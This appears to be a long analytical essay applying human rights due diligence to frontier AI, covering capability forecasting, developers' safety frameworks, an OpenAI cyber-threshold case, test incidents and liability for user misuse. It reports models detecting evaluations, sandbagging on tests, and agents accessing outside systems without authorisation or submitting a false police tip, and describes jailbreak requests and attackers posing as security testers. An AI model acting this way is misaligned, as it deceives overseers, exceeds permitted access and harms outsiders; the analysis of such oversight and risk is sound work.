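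Answering questions about an experiment is easier than doing the experiment. The company Active Site ran a randomised trial of whether access to language models improved people's laboratory skills. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of a large outbreak after seeing the results. Models could answer such questions much earlier than experts expected, and experts are still working out how much danger this ability brings.

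### Gains after training

A model can also become more capable after its developer has finished training and testing it, because people find better ways to use it. Pimpale's team gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet a few simple tools, including a command line and a file editor, and it solved about 33% of the bugs in SWE-Bench Verified. Another group had built a more elaborate system around the same model and reached 62.2%. A developer that tested only the simple version would have seen the model solve just over half as many bugs as it could with the more elaborate system.

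Sometimes a change in the wording of a prompt is enough to reveal an ability. In *chain-of-thought* prompting, the user prompts the model to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Wei and colleagues found that this helped only models with about 100 billion parameters or more. GPT-3 came out in 2020, but the research they cite on getting such reasoning from it without worked examples dates from 2022, so for two years people assessing GPT-3 had no published version of that technique to test it with.

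*Fine-tuning*, which is further training on a smaller and more specialised set of examples, can add further abilities, but its effects on a small model may not predict its effects on a larger one. In one case that Wei and colleagues describe, fine-tuning on tasks written as instructions made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks but improved much larger ones. A safety team that had tried the method only on a small model would have wrongly concluded that it was useless. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) takes a more cautious approach by estimating the best performance, rather than the average, that models with a given training budget reach after such extra work. That suits due diligence because the most skilled users may include the most dangerous ones.

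People can also combine a model with other systems, and the combination may have abilities that the model lacks on its own. In September 2026, OpenAI solved the Millennium Prize Problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Smithsonian Magazine's *AI may have solved a longstanding math problem* reports that a group of AI agents produced the proof and that OpenAI verified it with Lean, a programming language for checking proofs. Asking one copy of the model a single question would have revealed little about what the group could do.

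An assessment therefore describes a model with certain tools on a certain date. Suppose the hospital group tests its message sorter in January and finds it safe. In June the supplier connects it to patients' records and lets it draft replies. The model is the same, but the January tests did not check whether it would reveal one patient's diagnosis to another. The Guiding Principles call for a new assessment when the operating environment changes. For an AI developer, a new prompting technique or a cheaper way to fine-tune should count as such a change, even if the developer had no part in it. A developer could also allow for later gains by requiring stronger safeguards somewhat below the level of ability it considers dangerous. Both precautions are much less effective once the developer has published the model's parameters.

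### Timing or ignorance

Developers had described several of the most worrying abilities well before models came close to them. In 2023 OpenAI published a framework that listed four areas of danger: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; and model autonomy, which includes a model's ability to improve itself. These areas cover help with biological weapons, the discovery of software vulnerabilities and automated AI research. All three are anticipated capabilities with an uncertain date. For automated research, as for the self-running laboratory, the harm is also unclear.

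Epoch AI's respondents also predicted whether OpenAI would raise its own danger ratings in 2025. They gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity and 65% for autonomy, and OpenAI raised both from low to medium. They gave only a 30% chance for the weapons category, which OpenAI raised from medium to high. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework that April, so the persuasion question could not be resolved.

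The weapons forecast was wrong about how models would gain the ability, even though the forecasters knew which ability they were looking for. A model could reach the high rating either by helping an expert develop a new kind of threat or by giving people with basic training meaningful help with creating a threat. Many forecasters argued that inventing a new threat would be too hard, which may well be true. But they did not expect models to be much use to people with little training, and the rating rose because models could help those people.

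Well-documented cases of abilities that nobody had described beforehand are much harder to find. The abilities that Wei and colleagues list in their work on emergence come almost entirely from tests, and somebody had to write each test before a model could pass it. People were surprised by when, or at what size, the models passed. Wei and colleagues do concede that researchers probably don't know the full range of tasks that language models can perform.

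Medical imaging offers better candidates. In 2018 Google researchers reported that a model could tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, which eye doctors had not known was possible. In 2022 another group reported that models could identify patients' self-reported race from X-rays, much as in the fracture software example. But the researchers had trained models to look for these things, so the ability did not appear by accident in a product already on sale. Chain-of-thought prompting also comes close, but the surprise was the technique, since computer scientists had wanted for decades to make machines reason in steps.

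There are few clear cases of abilities that nobody anticipated, but this may partly reflect how people look for them. The organisers of a forecasting tournament cannot ask about an ability that nobody has thought of, and the environmental audits of mines had the same limitation. Users may also discover abilities and never publish their findings. Broad categories hide some surprises too, because almost any new way of breaking into a computer counts as "cybersecurity" and so looks anticipated afterwards.

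On the evidence so far, most of the problem is uncertainty about when an ability will arrive and how strong it will be. Not knowing which abilities will emerge is a smaller part, though nobody can say how much smaller. The sceptic's fourth premise is therefore wrong about the abilities that developers already list, because a company can prepare for a harm without knowing when it will occur. But it should not plan around the median forecast. A developer that had relied on the virology experts' forecast and scheduled its safeguards for 2030 would have been about five years late.

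## How frontier developers assess risk, and where their method fails

A developer can prepare for a dangerous ability without forecasting when it will arrive. It can decide in advance what to do if a test shows that a model has the ability, and then keep testing. Most leading developers have written rules of this kind into a frontier safety framework, a published policy for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks from their models. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar policies, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI.

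### From a threat to a decision

The developer begins by choosing which threats to prepare for. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), an ability goes on the main list only if it meets five criteria:

1. There is a plausible route from the ability to the harm.
2. OpenAI can measure the ability.
3. The harm would be severe, meaning that it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars.
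4. Nobody could have done the same harm as cheaply, or on the same scale, with the tools of 2021.
5. The harm would be immediate or impossible to undo.

Three areas qualify: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and a model's ability to speed up AI research.

The developer then defines capability thresholds. OpenAI has two in each area, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model reaches the Critical level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack given only a general goal.

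OpenAI staff test each new model in ways meant to reveal everything it can do. A model at the High level needs strong safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level also needs them during development, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified those safeguards. An internal group recommends what to do, the company's leaders accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees them.

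The method's main advantage over human rights due diligence is that developers decide in advance how they will respond. A mining company usually assesses a project before deciding how to respond, and by then it may have strong reasons to go ahead. A developer that publishes a threshold commits itself to a response before it has paid for the model or knows which rival is about to release a similar one.

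Unlike a score in the OECD's likelihood column, a threshold doesn't depend on a record of past harm. OpenAI accepts that a new danger may call for significant safeguards even if the harm has never happened.

Under the second criterion, an ability that nobody can measure cannot go on the main list, however dangerous it is. OpenAI keeps a separate research list for abilities that don't yet meet all five criteria, including help with nuclear weapons and a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown. Neither list covers abilities that nobody has thought of.

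### Anthropic's four thresholds

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026. It contains four thresholds:

- **Known chemical and biological weapons:** a model could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage.
- **New chemical and biological weapons:** a model could replace the rare specialists, perhaps a few hundred worldwide, whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon.
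- **Sabotage by AI systems:** AI systems that people rely on heavily, and that have wide access to sensitive assets, could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely.
- **Automated research:** models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or automation has dramatically accelerated AI progress.

The last threshold resembles the self-running laboratory described earlier, and Anthropic has found it hard to define. "Dramatic acceleration" means roughly a doubling of the rate of progress. Suppose developers normally use three times as much computing power each year, and their methods become three times as efficient. The effective scale of training then grows by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9 each year, or 9 × 9 = 81 over two years. The rate of progress has doubled if that 81-fold growth happens in one year.

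Anthropic reworded this threshold in April 2026 and again in July. The July version clarifies that the threshold is not crossed if AI tools speed up research but something else slows it enough to keep overall progress steady. OpenAI's nearest equivalent requires progress at five times the 2024 pace, sustained for several months. A sustained doubling of the pace of progress could therefore cross Anthropic's threshold without meeting OpenAI's speed requirement.

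Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a *Risk Report* on its released models and on internal models that pose significantly greater risks. Covering internal models is sensible because a model can do harm before anyone outside the company uses it. Each report must describe the threats, test results, safeguards and remaining risk, and record where Anthropic departed from the practices it described last time. This is similar to the tracking and communicating steps in due diligence.

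Each report must also explain whether the benefits of the models justify the risks. Human rights due diligence has no such step, because a company cannot offset harm to some people by helping others. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer make the final judgement, and nobody has to consult the people who would bear the risk.

### Other frameworks, the EU Code and California's law

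Google DeepMind has a similar system of "critical capability levels" in its *Frontier Safety Framework*, whose third version appeared in September 2025. It also sets alert thresholds, which are meant to warn developers before a model reaches a critical level, so that the model doesn't cross it between rounds of tests. One critical level concerns harmful manipulation, meaning the ability to change people's beliefs and behaviour substantially in high-stakes situations.

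The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* (2025) is voluntary, but developers that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's safety chapter covers only the most advanced models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53, 2025) requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it.

| Document | Named dangers | Size of harm |
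|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI, automated research | Existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems; no figure |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research, misaligned AI | "Severe"; no figure |
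| EU Code of Practice, 2025 | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and others the developer finds | Significant impact on the EU market; no figure |
| SB 53, 2025 | Weapons of mass destruction, unsupervised cyberattacks and serious crimes, loss of control | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident |

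The numerical floors differ greatly. The dam collapse at Brumadinho killed 270 people, more than five times California's figure but far below OpenAI's. The Guiding Principles have no floor, so an impact on a single person can count as severe.

California's definition also requires a catastrophic risk to be "foreseeable and material", so a developer doesn't have to assess a catastrophe that nobody could have foreseen. But it must report some incidents, such as a death or injury caused by loss of control over a model, whether or not anyone foresaw them.

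The EU Code is the most useful of these documents for unanticipated capabilities, because a developer that signs it must look for risks beyond the four named dangers. It must list other risks its model could pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code's examples include discrimination and loss of privacy. The developer then decides which of the listed risks are "systemic", which means among other things that they stem from the most advanced abilities and could spread widely.

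Developers must also do *open-ended testing*, in which testers look for unexpected behaviour instead of scoring a model on a fixed set of tasks. A developer might give a new model to nurses, accountants and locksmiths for a month and ask them to report anything that surprises them. Testers might well find an ability like the one in the X-ray example this way, but only if they happened to try something that revealed it. Even then, the developer could decide that the result was too minor to be a systemic risk. The X-ray model itself would fall outside the Code, which does not cover specialised medical software.

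Signatories must also estimate when they will have a model at the next level of risk. Past forecasts have predicted dates that were too late, so a developer should have its safeguards ready well before the estimated date.

These rules have already affected what companies cover. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its main framework in 2025 and said it would deal with the risk through other means, such as restrictions on political campaigning. In May 2026 it published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), which explains how it meets California's law and the EU Code and includes a section on harmful manipulation.

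### A threshold that slowed a release

On 7 August 2026, Astra, an OpenAI model under development, triggered one of these rules. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, a threshold it had written more than a year earlier. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet new security controls and began to monitor every use of the model as an agent.

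OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that in further tests the model found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into a working attack, which took over a computer when the browser opened a file. On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra met the threshold, but that its safeguards were now strong enough for release. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests that used tricks to get forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for its predecessor. About one in 12 of these requests still got past the model, so OpenAI also relied on separate filters and monitoring. It released Astra on 3 September, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), less than four weeks after the first warning.

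The response raised OpenAI's costs and delayed some of its training. Monitoring alone added roughly 20% to the computing power used by the work it covered, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI also postponed its largest planned run of *reinforcement learning*, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, until 28 August.

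The threshold was only one reason for the delay. In the weeks before the announcement, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks afterwards. Outsiders cannot tell how much OpenAI would have slowed down without that accident.

OpenAI also interpreted its own rule leniently. The framework called for a halt to development until the company had specified safeguards for the Critical level, but some training and testing of Astra continued. OpenAI could reply that it specified its new controls immediately and stopped any work that fell short of them. But no outsider had to agree that the controls were good enough. Still, under the rule, OpenAI reopened and changed its plan in response to a new finding, which did not happen under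 Western Australian law at Juukan Gorge.

### When the tests give no clear answer

Astra was a relatively easy case, because a tester can see whether an attack on a browser works. It is much harder to test whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, because testers can't let a volunteer try to make one.

Anthropic (2026) describes a "zone of ambiguity" in its account of the policy's February 2026 rewrite. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing doesn't prove that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were unclear, and such trials take so long that stronger models are available by the time they end. The company applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution.

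Anthropic now says it cannot give highly specific details in advance about which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. The first version of its policy was more precise and required a fixed safety margin, so that tests would give warning while a model was still well short of the dangerous level. Anthropic dropped the fixed margin in October 2024 because it could not confidently predict how large it needed to be. Google DeepMind's alert thresholds depend on the same kind of prediction.

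The tests for automated research have had similar problems. Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that ruling out that its model had reached the threshold at the time required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". One of these was a survey of how staff used the model. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed the resulting Risk Report and found that the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to provide much evidence about the risk. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no".

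METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, relying on evidence from after the model's release, including its own tests. It wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the report. This is a good argument for outside review, but the timing is a concern because the better evidence arrived when people were already using the model.

By August, Anthropic's most concrete tests no longer detected improvements in its models, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The company was less confident in its assessment of an unreleased model than in earlier reports. It had also raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low".

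Models also increasingly detect when they are being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, describes this and other changes that make oversight harder. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test is like the Karachi factory that reportedly put out fire extinguishers just for audits. OpenAI tested whether Astra would break into nearby systems instead of solving its assigned task. Astra never did, whereas its predecessor had tried to in 56% of the tests. Astra may be safer, but a model that detected the test could have produced the same result.

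If a model deliberately underperforms on a test, OpenAI plans either to find a better way to bring out the ability or to assume the highest plausible score. The second option is burdensome if the model is less capable than assumed, but it doesn't depend on getting the model to reveal its full ability.

### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic presented its policy as a commitment not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The policy also had numbered tiers of safeguards, including requirements for models more capable than current ones. When Anthropic rewrote the policy that month, it removed the commitment to pause and stopped specifying the later tiers, but kept the safeguards already in place.

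Anthropic gave several reasons. The thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous, so crossing one did not give other companies and governments the clear signal it had hoped for. Governments had moved slowly. One company might also be unable to achieve the strongest safeguards alone, since the research organisation RAND had judged the highest standard of security against theft by states to be "currently not possible".

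The main argument is that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful companies set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Williams and Freund mention another problem with the old policy, which gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could force it to pay for very costly safeguards or stop work.

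Anthropic now promises to delay if it has a clear lead with a model that can automate research, or if all its serious competitors have strong safeguards that it has yet to match. The situation that seems most likely falls between these two, with several companies close together and some of them careless. In that case, Anthropic says only that it would strongly consider a pause.

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but became more positive when they looked at it closely. They think it makes the release of a dangerously risky model more likely, and they worry that other companies will weaken their own promises without offering anything in return. But the old promise had an escape clause in case competitors did not take similar precautions, and Williams and Freund had already doubted that Anthropic would really pause. They prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not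 keep, and they value the Risk Reports, though Anthropic still largely reports on itself.

Their verdict is fair about honesty, but it doesn't settle whether competition is a good excuse. Under the Guiding Principles, a clothing brand may not use a factory with locked exits just because its rivals do. Anthropic's argument differs because the company claims that stopping would leave the public less safe, as the buyers who left Congo left mining families worse off. A company can make that claim in good faith, but it profits if people accept it, so someone else should check it. The brands in the Bangladesh Accord faced a similar problem with competitors and dealt with it by signing a contract that bound them all.

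Other companies' promises are also weak. In December 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in safety-critical industries (*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted all the best practices in the twelve frameworks would have scored 52%. Almost none of the companies set numerical limits on acceptable risk, named the capabilities that would make them pause development, or looked systematically for unknown risks.

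The scores measure what companies have written down, so a careful company with a vague document would score badly. The scores also predate the changes of 2026. But the last gap matters a great deal for unanticipated capabilities, because a company can find these only by looking for things that aren't on its list.

### Harm to outsiders during tests

The tests developers run to prevent harm can themselves hurt people. Anthropic described four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Staff had told the models they were in a simulation, but a set-up mistake had connected the models to the internet.

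Finding the incidents was slow. Anthropic used AI agents to search roughly 141,000 transcripts of tests in which a model might have had internet access, and found three cases. The search missed some transcripts, and staff discovered the fourth case, which had happened in January, while gathering material for METR in August 2026.

In July 2026 another Claude model sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip…*, 2026). The tip was marked as spam, so it may have done little damage. If detectives had believed it, they could have wasted days on it or questioned an innocent person. The police called Anthropic's two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Anthropic described this and similar actions on real websites in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal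 use* (2026), and it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

No capability threshold would have prevented the false tip. The model was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and filling in a web form requires no dangerous ability. The risk came from the connection to the internet. The developer could have covered that risk in an ordinary due diligence assessment of the testing programme by asking which outsiders the tests could reach and how those outsiders would find out. The Guiding Principles apply to all of a company's activities, including its tests, and here the developer's own model caused the harm while running on the developer's own computers.

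OpenAI learned something similar from the Hugging Face incident. It had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and left out some tests and training runs in which models used tools. It now monitors all such tests and training runs for models at least as capable as Astra's predecessor.

### Assessors inside the companies

In late 2026 both companies gave outside assessors much closer access. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that six METR staff would have employee-like access, and compared them to the examiners regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions.

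OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. They work on site in a secure environment, where they assess models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems. The arrangement includes a dispute procedure and rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. Each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the assessor to delay publication.

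This outside review is much better than a Risk Report that a company writes about itself. Outsiders can see how staff run the tests, and preparing material for METR had already led Anthropic to find the fourth incident. METR (2026) had also reviewed an unredacted report, unavailable to the public, on the risk of sabotage by a Claude model.

The assessors still have less power than the Accord's engineers. They can publish criticism, but they cannot stop a release, and no group of customers has agreed to stop buying if the assessors find a serious problem. Unlike bank examiners, who work for a regulator that can penalise the bank, they have access because the developer agreed to it. Assessors working to an agreed scope can also easily miss problems just outside it, as the Accord's engineers missed the boilers.

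Anthropic's policy requires a full external review of a Risk Report only if a model has crossed the automated research threshold and the public version omits important information. Anthropic itself decides whether both conditions are met, although the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can ask for a review at any time. The reviewers must not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their income, and nobody involved may have a financial interest in Anthropic. These terms are better than those in Gujarat, where the plants hired their own auditors.

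### Harms that no threshold covers

The frameworks leave out most of the harm that human rights due diligence is meant to address. If the hospital's message sorter underrates the complaints of patients who write in a second language, some of them may die, but far too few to meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. The insurer's use of X-rays to discriminate would probably not meet any of the definitions. Developers can also drop catastrophic dangers from their lists. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic removed nuclear and radiological weapons, and references to cyber operations, from its policy in February 2026 without explaining why.

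The companies acknowledge that these documents don't cover everything. Anthropic points to its usage policy and its research on social effects, and OpenAI states that its other safety work deals with less severe harms. A separate procedure for catastrophic risks is reasonable, because staff who must also investigate thousands of smaller complaints may neglect those risks. But a usage policy mainly restricts what customers may do, and doesn't require the company to find out whom its products are hurting.

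The experts who choose the threats and review the reports are mostly specialists in AI, weapons or security. Anthropic's external reviewers, for example, must have significant experience of evaluating dangerous AI abilities. The policy does not require Anthropic to consult the people who might be harmed, even where they are easy to identify, as the police and the website owners in the 2026 incidents were.

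The frameworks also do not provide for remedy. The EU Code requires developers to report serious incidents, including breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, to the authorities, but it does not require them to compensate the people harmed. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, but only the state's attorney general can seek them, and the law gives a person injured by a model no claim against its developer.

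## Dual-use capabilities and responsibility for what users do

In the case of the false police tip, the developer's model caused the harm during the developer's own test. Much of the harm feared from capable models would begin with a user's request. The sceptic's second premise is that due diligence needs a responsible party with influence over whoever does the harm, and a developer may have little influence over a user. It may not know the user's name, and it may be unable to remove the capability that the user misuses without hurting people who rely on it for good reasons.

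Suppose a developer runs a speech model on its own computers and sells access to it. The model transcribes recordings and reads text aloud. Months after launch, users discover that it can copy a person's voice from ten seconds of recording. People who are losing their speech to motor neurone disease use it to keep talking in their own voices. A debt collection firm uses it to find out where debtors work by phoning them in the voices of their relatives.

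### One misuse, with the facts changed

The developer's position is best if it tested the model carefully without finding the ability, the firm has a clean record and nobody has complained. In that case, the firm causes the harm and the developer is only directly linked to it. The developer should press the firm to stop, but it owes the debtors no remedy.

Under the commentary on the OECD's revised guidelines for multinational enterprises (OECD, 2023), a company contributes to a harm only if its activity "causes, facilitates or incentivises" another party to do the harm. Minor or trivial contributions don't count. The OECD's 2018 guidance lists three factors to consider: how much the company increased the risk, how far it could or should have foreseen the harm, and how much its own precautions helped.

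Suppose a debtor complains and sends the developer a recording of a call. If the developer does nothing and the firm makes another thousand calls, the developer has contributed to those calls but not to the earlier ones, so it owes a share of the remedy only to the later victims.

The developer bears more responsibility if its testers found the ability before launch and managers rejected a simple safeguard. For example, the model could have refused to copy a voice until the speaker read out a random sentence. The debtors' relatives would never have done this for the firm, so the check would probably have prevented the calls. In that case, the developer contributed to every call, including the first, even if it had never heard of the firm.

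A customer's bad record also matters. Suppose a regulator had fined the firm two years earlier for impersonating police officers. The developer could have found this out before the sale, just as the seller of the surveillance product could have learned of the employer's union-busting. The OECD, in its AI guidance, suggests criteria for flagging risky sales, extra checks before approving them, and incentives for sales staff that reflect the company's policies on responsible conduct. But the record alone would not have been enough to predict these calls, because the developer thought it was selling transcription. It could have known that the firm was willing to impersonate police officers, but not that the model would help the firm do so.

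The three categories fit less well when a model chooses the harmful method itself. Suppose the firm asks an AI agent to find out where a debtor works, and the agent decides to impersonate her sister. The firm asked for information it might have obtained lawfully. It may have contributed to the harm by failing to supervise the agent, but the developer trained the model that chose the method, so there is a good case that the developer caused the harm. The second premise is weak here, because the developer has more influence than anyone else over how its model pursues a goal.

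### Individual consumers

The user might instead be a private individual, such as a man who copies a voice to trick his former wife's sister into revealing where his former wife now lives. Under the OECD commentary, people who act for purposes unrelated to business, commerce or government are "not generally considered 'business relationships'". A company can still contribute to harm that these users cause.

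A company is directly linked to a harm only through a business relationship, so this category normally does not apply when the user is a consumer. The developer then either contributed to the man's conduct or was not involved in it. Under the guidelines, a developer that did not contribute to the harm should still press the debt collection firm to stop, but it has no matching duty towards the man's former wife. She may be in greater danger than the debtors, and the developer could close the man's account as easily as the firm's.

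The OECD's rule on foreseeable misuse applies whoever the user is, so the gap is narrower than it looks. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Updated OECD Guidelines reconfirm downstream application of due diligence* welcomes the 2023 text as a clearer statement that due diligence extends to the use of products. The UN Guiding Principles define business relationships more loosely, to include any "entity directly linked to" a company's operations, products or services. An individual might count as an entity, although the word usually suggests an organisation.

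For a consumer chatbot, the important question is usually whether the developer contributed to the harm. Since the developer cannot look up an anonymous user's record, the answer depends mostly on its safeguards and how it responds to complaints. The developer chose to allow anonymous use, which weakens any objection that it did not know who the user was. Identity checks for everyone would be a poor solution, though, because they would expose dissidents and people seeking health advice. The developer could instead require checks for copying voices and leave transcription open to all.

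### What a developer can control after release

A developer's leverage over misuse depends largely on where the model runs, and most importantly on whether the developer has released the model's *weights*, the learned numbers that make up most of its parameters. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model without the developer.

| How people get the model | What the developer can see | What it can do about misuse |
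|---|---|---|
| Through the developer's own app | Requests and answers, within the limits of its privacy rules | Refuse requests, limit or suspend the account, withdraw the model |
| Through another company's product, with the model on the developer's computers | Usually the requests, but often not who made them | Restrict the other company's access, or press it to remove the user |
| As a licensed copy on a customer's computers | Only what the customer reports | Withhold updates and support, end the licence, sue |
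| As freely downloadable weights | Almost nothing | Sue a known user for breaking the licence |

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude in attempts to break into about thirty organisations, and had succeeded in a few cases. The attackers got Claude to help by presenting the work as legitimate security testing. Anthropic investigated for ten days, banned accounts as it identified them and notified the organisations affected. The bans came too late for some victims, and a banned user can return under another name or switch to another developer. But if the attackers had run the model from downloaded weights, Anthropic would have had no accounts to ban and probably no evidence of the attacks.

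Users can remove a downloaded model's safeguards by fine-tuning it. A developer that regrets a release can ask websites to take the weights down, but existing copies still work. The OECD suggests licences as a legal guardrail, but says they may be hard to enforce for downloadable models.

The second premise is therefore largely correct about open weights after release. Before release, however, the developer has complete control and knows it is about to give it up. Under the OECD commentary, a company that may lose influence over a product once it is sold should concentrate on prevention "prior to and at the point of sale", which for open weights means before the upload. The developer should test what people could do after fine-tuning the model, and leave a wide margin for abilities that nobody has yet found. It could also offer the model on its own computers for a year first, because users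 would probably discover the voice copying while the developer could still respond.

A common defence of open release is that similar models are already available, so one more adds little to the risk. If that is true of a particular ability, the developer's contribution may well be minor. But the developer needs evidence for each dangerous ability, and the first company to release a model with that ability cannot use this defence.

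Open release also has benefits. A patient who depends on the speech model could keep her voice if the developer shut down, and a hospital could process recordings without sending them to anyone else. Under the UN interpretive guide, these benefits do not cancel out the harm to debtors. The OECD suggests that companies consider a system's benefits when choosing between precautions. These positions are compatible because the developer can choose a consent check over a ban on voice copying to take account of patients' needs, but it must still address the harm to debtors, even if patients gain more than debtors lose.

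### Two sellers of surveillance technology

Makers of surveillance technology have faced legal action over their customers' conduct for more than a decade. In 2007 the French company Amesys agreed to supply Muammar Gaddafi's government in Libya with Eagle, a system for monitoring internet traffic. After rebels took Tripoli in August 2011, journalists found a monitoring centre there that had used the system. Two human rights organisations, FIDH and the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, filed a criminal complaint in France that October. Libyan witnesses said interrogators had tortured them and confronted them with their own messages.

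In 2021, almost ten years after the complaint, investigating judges in Paris charged Amesys and its former head with complicity in torture. The charges are not a finding of guilt, and the company has denied wrongdoing. The French government had said the sale needed no export licence. But torture in Gaddafi's prisons was well documented by 2007, so a check on the customer would have revealed the danger even though the product was new to Libya.

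A case against the Israeli company NSO Group produced a clearer result. NSO sells Pegasus, spyware that can take over a phone, to government agencies for use against criminals and terrorists. WhatsApp sued NSO in California after discovering in 2019 that Pegasus had targeted about 1,400 of its users' devices, including those of journalists and human rights activists. NSO argued that its customers chose the targets and operated the spyware. According to WhatsApp's court filings, a customer only had to enter a phone number, and NSO's system carried out every other step. NSO had also cut off ten customers for abuse, which shows it had considerable leverage over them.

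In December 2024 the judge held NSO liable for breaking US and Californian computer-crime laws and WhatsApp's terms of service. In May 2025 a jury awarded WhatsApp about $445,000 in compensation and $167 million in punitive damages. The judge later cut the punitive award to about $4 million and ordered NSO to stop targeting WhatsApp.

A developer that runs a model on its own computers resembles NSO more than Amesys, because it can often stop a customer's misuse and may take part in the harmful act itself. But the judgment does not establish a general duty to take responsibility for what users do. The court applied rules against hacking, and the award went to WhatsApp, not to the people whose phones Pegasus had targeted. NSO had also adopted a human rights policy in 2019 that it said followed the UN Guiding Principles, so having a policy is poor evidence that a seller controls its customers.

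Checking customers is also much easier for a spyware company, which has a limited number of government customers and an obviously dangerous product. A general-purpose model may have hundreds of millions of users, most of whom want help with letters or homework. The precedents therefore apply best to AI products that a developer sells to known customers for a sensitive purpose.

### What the EU directive covers

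The OECD guidelines are voluntary, and the surveillance cases relied on criminal and computer law. The Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive of 2024 is the main law that makes human rights due diligence compulsory across the European Union. It originally covered EU companies with more than 1,000 employees and €450 million in worldwide turnover. Amendments in February 2026 raised those thresholds to 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion. Non-EU companies only have to meet the turnover threshold, based on what they earn inside the EU. Clifford Chance's briefing *Omnibus I* estimates that the amendments may remove 70% of the companies from the directive's scope.

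Member states have until 26 July 2028 to put the amended directive into national law, a year before companies must comply with it. Companies may begin with reasonably available information, then examine the areas where harm is most likely and most severe. Clifford Chance notes that companies no longer have to end a business relationship as a last resort.

The amendments removed the EU-wide rules under which victims could have claimed damages. National law will now determine whether a company that breaches its duties must compensate them. According to Noerr's *CSDDD* (2026), another law firm's briefing, the maximum fine will be 3% of worldwide turnover, and states must still ensure that courts can order companies to disclose evidence. Noerr also reports a new clause that allows the EU to reconsider common liability rules, but Clifford Chance finds no such clause in the final text.

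The definition of a company's "chain of activities" matters more for AI misuse than any of these changes. It covers suppliers, including those that help to develop a product or service. On the customers' side, it covers only business partners that distribute, transport or store a product for the company or on its behalf. It does not cover customers' use of the product. The debt collection firm's calls would therefore fall outside the developer's chain, as would anything done by someone who downloaded the weights. French vigilance law may go further, since the Paris court made TotalEnergies include the emissions from customers' use of its fuel.

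A claimant might still argue that running a model is part of the developer's own operations, which the directive does cover. The speech model produced the false voices on the developer's computers, much as Pegasus operated through NSO's system. This argument is plausible but untested, and it wouldn't work for a model running on someone else's computer.

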